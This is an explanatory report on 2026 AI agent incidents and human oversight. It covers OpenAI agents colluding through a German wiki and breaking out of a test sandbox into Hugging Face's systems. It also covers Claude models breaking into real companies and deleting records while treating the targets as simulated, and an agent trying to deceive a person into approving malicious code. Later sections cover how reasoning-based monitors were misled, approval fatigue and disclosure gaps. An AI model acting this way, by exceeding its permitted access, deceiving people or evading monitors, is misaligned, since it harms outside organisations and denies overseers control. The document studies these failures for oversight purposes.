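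Companies often turn off safeguards for evaluations, such as the filters that normally block hacking, so they can measure what a model is capable of. These tests also had little supervision. OpenAI had automatic monitors on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on the security tests that went wrong in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a similar gap. The company watched some high-risk evaluations live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

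### The German wiki

In May and June 2026, OpenAI agents used DseWiki, a German programming wiki edited by volunteers, to leave one another thousands of messages, including answers to a timed test they were taking. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, puts the agents' total at more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE reports roughly 17,000 posts, which is about 280 a day.

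These agents had permission to use the web, so they did not have to escape from anything to reach the site. They did little to hide their origin and signed some pages with names such as "OpenAIResearcher". The site's moderators noticed the flood and began deleting pages in June. Outside researchers looking for unauthorised AI behaviour found the activity in late August. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history and published their report on 4 September, the day Reuters broke the story.

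OpenAI confirmed the episode the next day but has not said when it first knew. *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) reports that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured staff, but the reported denial doesn't address the claim about executives. Two members of Congress had written to OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in in July to ask whether it knew of similar cases. One of them, Pat Ryan, said the company had refused to answer.

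OpenAI argued that the wiki resembled behaviour it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for reporting such things. The first point has some merit. On 26 August, OpenAI had written that its agents sometimes left notes for one another on outside systems. But it had described this as a general pattern, with a hypothetical example, and named no site, so a volunteer moderator in Germany could not have learned from it who was filling the wiki.

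The second point is also partly right. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the European code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but would not say when the report arrived.

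Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found more sites that agents had used, and by 9 September Fortune had reported 12 of them. On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of concerning behaviour from the previous six months. It also introduced a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Nolan that existing US transparency laws would not have covered the wiki, and that the law should change so the public hears of the next case whichever company is responsible.

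### Seven weeks from the first sign to the alarm

A more serious incident occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents got past the restrictions designed to isolate them during a difficult security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

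In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal service and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the outage did not know how much the May findings mattered. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed some of the gaps and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The tests then resumed. By 8 July the agents were communicating again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face.

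Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. OpenAI's first effective alarm, about suspicious activity on its own network, came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in and more than seven weeks after the first sighting. On 21 July OpenAI notified Hugging Face and published a first statement. A week later it added that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it was contacting the services' owners.

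OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so they ought to do well on it. Some agents had also objected in their written reasoning to the others' actions, but no monitor was reading that reasoning during the test, so nobody was alerted. Better monitors would have helped in July, but they would not have solved the problem in May, when people saw the warning signs but the information went no further.

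The independent review contains little information about that failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days that two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent at OpenAI. It gives the review period as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune reports that OpenAI had asked for a shorter one, 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the sighting in May and the alarm on 19 July, so the review is much more informative about the agents than about how OpenAI supervised them.

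### Anthropic's search of its own records

Anthropic began looking for similar cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's statement. That day it found runs in which Claude might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its security evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 runs found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations in a total of six runs, the earliest in April.

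Anthropic tried to notify the organisations on 27 July, but had reached only two of them when it published its account three days later. Neither had noticed anything. In the worst case, Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In September Anthropic added that the model had also deleted records.

In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set of runs that its first search had missed. They included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This discovery led to the search of 481 million transcripts, which turned up nothing else as serious.

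| | Activity began | First people known to notice | Company began to act | Public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wiki | May | The site's moderators, in June | Not published | 4 September, from outside researchers |
| Hugging Face | Unauthorised messages in May; break-in on 11 July | An OpenAI team, in late May | Partly on 5 July; fully on 19 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
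| Anthropic's first three cases | April for the earliest | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 23 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Anthropic, in August | August | September |

Anthropic published its findings a week after it began searching, but it began only because a competitor had disclosed a problem. By then, Anthropic's earliest known break-in was about six months old. Each of these runs involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, so a person or program checking every few hours would have had several chances to stop it.

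### What a misconfigured test can explain

The tests in Anthropic's four cases came from one outside company, Irregular. Each was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve hidden information. The prompt stated that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company.

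In July Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values. The argument has some merit, because Anthropic had asked the model to attack something, told it that nothing it could reach was real, and set no limits on where it could search. The models went through a connection that people had left open, although ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) describes them as having "escaped". If the test environment had been properly sealed, none of the break-ins would have happened.

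The open connection doesn't explain what the models did when they found evidence that the systems were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, assumed the company was part of the exercise, and continued. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from various points in its transcript after changing the evidence. Stronger signs of a real system made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

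An internal research model stopped on its own when it concluded that its target was real, and in July Anthropic treated this as an encouraging sign. In most reruns, however, the same model continued.

Anthropic withdrew its earlier reading in September. It now attributes the conduct to the models' biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to their recklessness in pursuing a narrow task. It also conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It is still unclear whether Mythos 5 in some sense knew that the systems were real, because examining the model's internal activity gave only weak evidence.

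The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access in its tests, which helps to separate the two explanations. *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports 19 unauthorised actions in 122 runs of a fictional security scenario. Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. At most about 16% of the runs were affected, since some may have contained several of these actions. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive a real person into approving malicious code. No harm resulted. A mistaken network setting can't explain these actions or the wiki, where the agents were allowed online and nobody had asked them to attack anything.

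Poor test design still contributed. OpenAI's security test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the break-in. An agent that rarely gives up will try unacceptable methods if it has no acceptable way to succeed. The harness also mattered, since OpenAI later found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could make attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

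Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is probably true of break-ins as serious as these, but the reasoning is less reassuring about milder misconduct, since the wiki agents were only trying to do well on a test. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may overstate how often they would harm a real system.

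### New monitors and their limits

Both companies paused some of their training and testing and extended their monitoring. OpenAI now requires monitors that read the model's written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Serious alerts page a person, who is expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also set clearer rules about who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it, which addresses what went wrong between May and July. At the end of August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

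For evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that checks a model's actions before they run. If the model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers who use models without the usual safeguards now have to verify that the environment is sealed and that the task can be solved. They also have to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet." That instruction still applies if the connection is open by mistake, when "You do not have internet access" would be false.

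When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the old transcripts, it found that a model's reasoning can mislead monitors that rely on it. One set, which reviews transcripts after the event, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. The monitors that block actions live caught the behaviour reliably. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which never receives the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three main cases. OpenAI's new rules depend heavily on written reasoning, and Nolan reports that the company's own tests of GPT-6 Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning reveals about misbehaviour.

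Anthropic found that staff had sometimes dismissed a monitor's correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use for longer. It has since tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### METR and the European Commission

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, examines Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public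 evidence suggested.

METR's criticism may not fully apply to the present arrangements, because the claim under review concerned July, before Anthropic introduced most of its new monitors. Still, the criticism means that readers of the public report would have formed too favourable a view. METR's separate inquiry into the four break-ins has much better terms than the review at OpenAI had. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, can be extended, and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic's employees may also share confidential information with the investigators.

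In October, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, disclosed that the Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The requests concern the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's first three cases. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers this kind of testing, since the Act exempts some research.

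On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. The cases could open in December, though the decision may slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

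## How much oversight agents get: usage data and disclosures

The test agents that broke into other organisations' systems had little live supervision. For agents in everyday use, the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026 and covering late 2025 and early 2026. Its Claude Code records show whole sessions, but almost all of them involve programming. It also uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's API, which other developers use to build agents on Claude. These calls cover a wider range of work, but Anthropic could examine each one only in isolation.

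### Longer turns and fewer approvals

A turn in Claude Code starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the 99.9th percentile (the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds) rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose steadily through several model releases, which suggests that better models weren't the only cause. Users may also have come to trust the agent with more ambitious tasks. After mid-January the figure fell somewhat, while the number of users doubled within about a month.

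Anthropic compares these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks of nearly five hours half the time, and concludes that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The comparison is weak evidence for that, as Anthropic partly concedes. METR's five hours is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs, and few people would leave an agent alone with a job it fails half the time. The turn lengths also come only from interactive sessions, so they probably leave out unattended scheduled runs like Holloran's.

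Experienced users gave Claude Code more autonomy but also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupted about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

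That is plausible, but an interruption rate per turn is hard to interpret. If experienced users also have longer turns, they have more time to interrupt each one, and the rate per hour of work may not have risen. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The records also can't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that experienced users didn't interrupt.

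### What "human involvement" means

Anthropic estimates from the API sample that 73% of tool calls had a human in the loop in some way and that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. It estimates that 0.8% had irreversible effects, such as an email sent to a customer.

The 73% is the share of calls in which Claude judged, from the system prompt and surrounding conversation, that a human seemed to be involved. It doesn't mean that a person approved each of those calls. Involvement is hard to judge because a transcript can contain a person's words when nobody is supervising, as when an agent moderates users' comments. When Anthropic checked a selection by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the figure as an upper bound. The bound is rough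 and applies only to supervision visible in the transcripts, since a customer may review an agent's work later in a system that Anthropic can't see.

Human involvement was lower for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler (67%), than for the simplest ones, such as editing a line of code (87%).

Even a small share of irreversible actions adds up because agents take so many actions. Suppose an agent makes one tool call a minute for eight hours, or 480 calls. At the average rate of 0.8%, about four would be irreversible. A company running 1,000 such agents every night would have about 3,840 irreversible actions a night. If 27% of those had no human involvement, as in the sample overall, that would be about 1,040 actions. If one in a hundred of these was a mistake, the company would have about ten mistakes a night that it couldn't undo.

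The step with the 27% is a guess, because Anthropic hasn't published how the two figures overlap. People may pay special attention to irreversible actions, in which case the number without a human could be close to zero, but it could also be all 3,840. Averages are also a poor guide to any particular agent, because nearly half the sampled calls were for software engineering, where most actions are easy to reverse, while an agent that answers customers' email does something irreversible with every reply. Some of the sampled actions were probably tests or simulations, which would make the real share smaller.

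Claude also rated groups of similar calls for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10. Heartbeat checks were among the most autonomous, scoring 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7 and 2.2.

### Do people read what they approve?

In newer figures from August 2026, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, so they do object when a request gives them something substantial to judge.

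The experiment in which paid testers stopped 13.6% of planted dangerous commands is better evidence. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Declining attention is the obvious explanation, though the testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips permission requests altogether. By June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. For 43%, this included a rule for a program such as Python, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything.

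Surveys outside Anthropic have found similar results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that approvals defeated the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

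*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who did not (70% against 43%). This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which might have explained it because heavier users hear about more incidents and see more requests. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages matter less than the pattern.

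People without a software background did better in one experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 lounge pass. Participants who decided whether to approve each action separately blocked about 60% of those seven.

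Yan's participants did much better than Anthropic's testers, probably because their task was easier. There were only 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third should have been refused. Anthropic's testers had to notice a single bad command among many routine technical ones, which is closer to what happens with a real agent. Yan's participants might have been more or less careful with their own bank accounts.

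Yan also tested whether people could avoid repeated requests by setting rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Setting the rules themselves may have made them feel safer than they were, although Yan's experiment can't confirm this.

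Even an attentive reviewer can lack the information to decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a request may not show what makes an action harmful. For example, an agent might ask to copy a customer list into a shared folder, which looks harmless unless the reviewer knows that the agent gave a stranger access to the folder ten minutes earlier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

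### Watching and interrupting instead

Anthropic argues that oversight can be effective without a person approving every action, as long as the person can intervene when it matters. Many developers try to work this way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt, redirect or stop agents when necessary, and 57% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they watch the agent's output and step in. But 40.2% of respondents to the Salerno survey also said they sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring.

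The reasons people give for interrupting are less reassuring. In Anthropic's data, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm. Wu and colleagues found that 65% of developers had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Dangerous commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings, so this doesn't prove that people miss them. But given these reasons, a rising interruption rate is mainly evidence that users keep the work on course. Nobody has shown that experienced users catch dangerous actions more often than new users do.

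Interrupting an agent also requires someone to be present, notice the problem in time and have a working stop control. Summer Yue was watching her agent but could not stop it from her phone. An agent that starts running at three in the morning normally has no one watching it. An approval request at least holds the action until someone answers, even if they answer carelessly.

One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from OpenAI's Codex, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

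The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. These stops are useful because they don't depend on a person watching, but Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Approval would work better if there were fewer requests. In the earlier example, an agent that asked only before irreversible actions would make about four requests in 480 calls, and a person could read four properly. But it is difficult to get software to recognise those four, especially when the harm comes from a combination of steps. It also helps to ask for approval of a plan. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve a plan at the start and a pull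 request at the end. Those two approvals don't cover a destructive command in between, so the agent would still need a sandbox or an automatic check such as Claude Code's classifier. Willison doubts that any such check could stop an agent from following a software package's instructions to download a second, malicious package. A person who wanted the tests to run would probably approve that download too.

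### What developers disclose

A person can supervise an agent only as far as the product allows. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public about them by the end of 2025. The team chose the agents from 95 candidates. Each had to work with limited oversight, pursue broad goals, take actions through tools and handle varied tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a public product usable without engineering skills. The index therefore excludes agents that AI companies run internally.

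For each agent, the team tried to fill in 45 fields, including its developer, tools, approval rules, monitoring and safety testing. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test the agents. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. Most of these gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 entries were empty.

| Subject | Agents with public information, out of 30 | Other findings |
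|---|---|---|
| Internal safety test results | 5 at most | 25 disclosed none |
| Testing by outsiders | 3 | No information for 23 |
| Safety document about the agent itself, not only its model | 4 | ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
| Sandboxing | 9 | Mostly developer tools and browser agents |
| Record of the agent's actions | 10 detailed, 6 summarised | 12 had no usage monitoring, or only warnings about usage limits |
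| Way to pause or stop it | 20 | 4 ran autonomously with no documented way to stop |

Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" only when they could confirm that something did not exist. An agent marked "None found" may still have a good stop control that its developer never described, and a company may show its test results privately to large customers. However, the team gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 entries received substantive comments. A developer with good results has a reason to publish them, so silence is some evidence against a product, though not strong evidence.

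Disclosing a safeguard doesn't show that it works, either. Some business platforms only let a customer stop all agents at once or withdraw the agent from use. The index also rates autonomy on the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which is based on the user's role. From least to most autonomous, the levels are operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Browser agents were mostly at the top two levels. At that time, users could not easily interrupt Perplexity's Comet once it had started a task.

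Claude Code was the only agent in the index with information in all eight safety fields, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus had information in one. The index predates OpenClaw's rise in popularity and the newer always-on agents from OpenAI, Google and Microsoft.

### Legal duties in December 2026

Neither the EU nor the United States has a general law requiring a person to approve each action an agent takes. The closest rules cover different things, and some do not apply yet.

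| Rule | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits on decisions made solely by automated means that seriously affect a person | In force |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable general-purpose models | Risk assessment and reports of serious incidents | In force |
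| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers | In force |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | Voluntary |

The AI Act has the most specific duties. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can monitor them, override their output and stop them. It also calls for those people to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

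Even then, the duties will probably not cover most of the agents people use at home or for programming, because whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, and tidying an inbox or fixing code does not normally count. The duties could apply to Mona at Andon's Stockholm café if the company lets it make decisions about recruiting, evaluating or dismissing employees, which are high-risk uses.

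The GDPR already imposes some similar requirements. If an agent alone rejected a job applicant in the EU, Article 22 would generally either forbid the decision or entitle the applicant to have a person reconsider it. Guidance from European data-protection authorities requires that person to have real influence over the outcome, so clicking "approve" on every rejection would not be enough.

In the United States, the duties in force fall mainly on the companies that develop the largest models. SB 53 does not specify how closely a business must watch an agent it has bought. The White House accord also covers developers, and six have agreed to set up safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would go further, but as of 4 December Congress had passed none of them. Ordinary contract, negligence and employment law still applies to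 whoever runs an agent.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how agents are regulated, thinks it is too early for governments to require particular forms of oversight. It also thinks a rule requiring approval of every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and the evidence on approvals supports this second claim. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to intervene but doesn't specify how. An operator whose high-risk agent runs overnight will still have to arrange for someone to be able to use the stop control.
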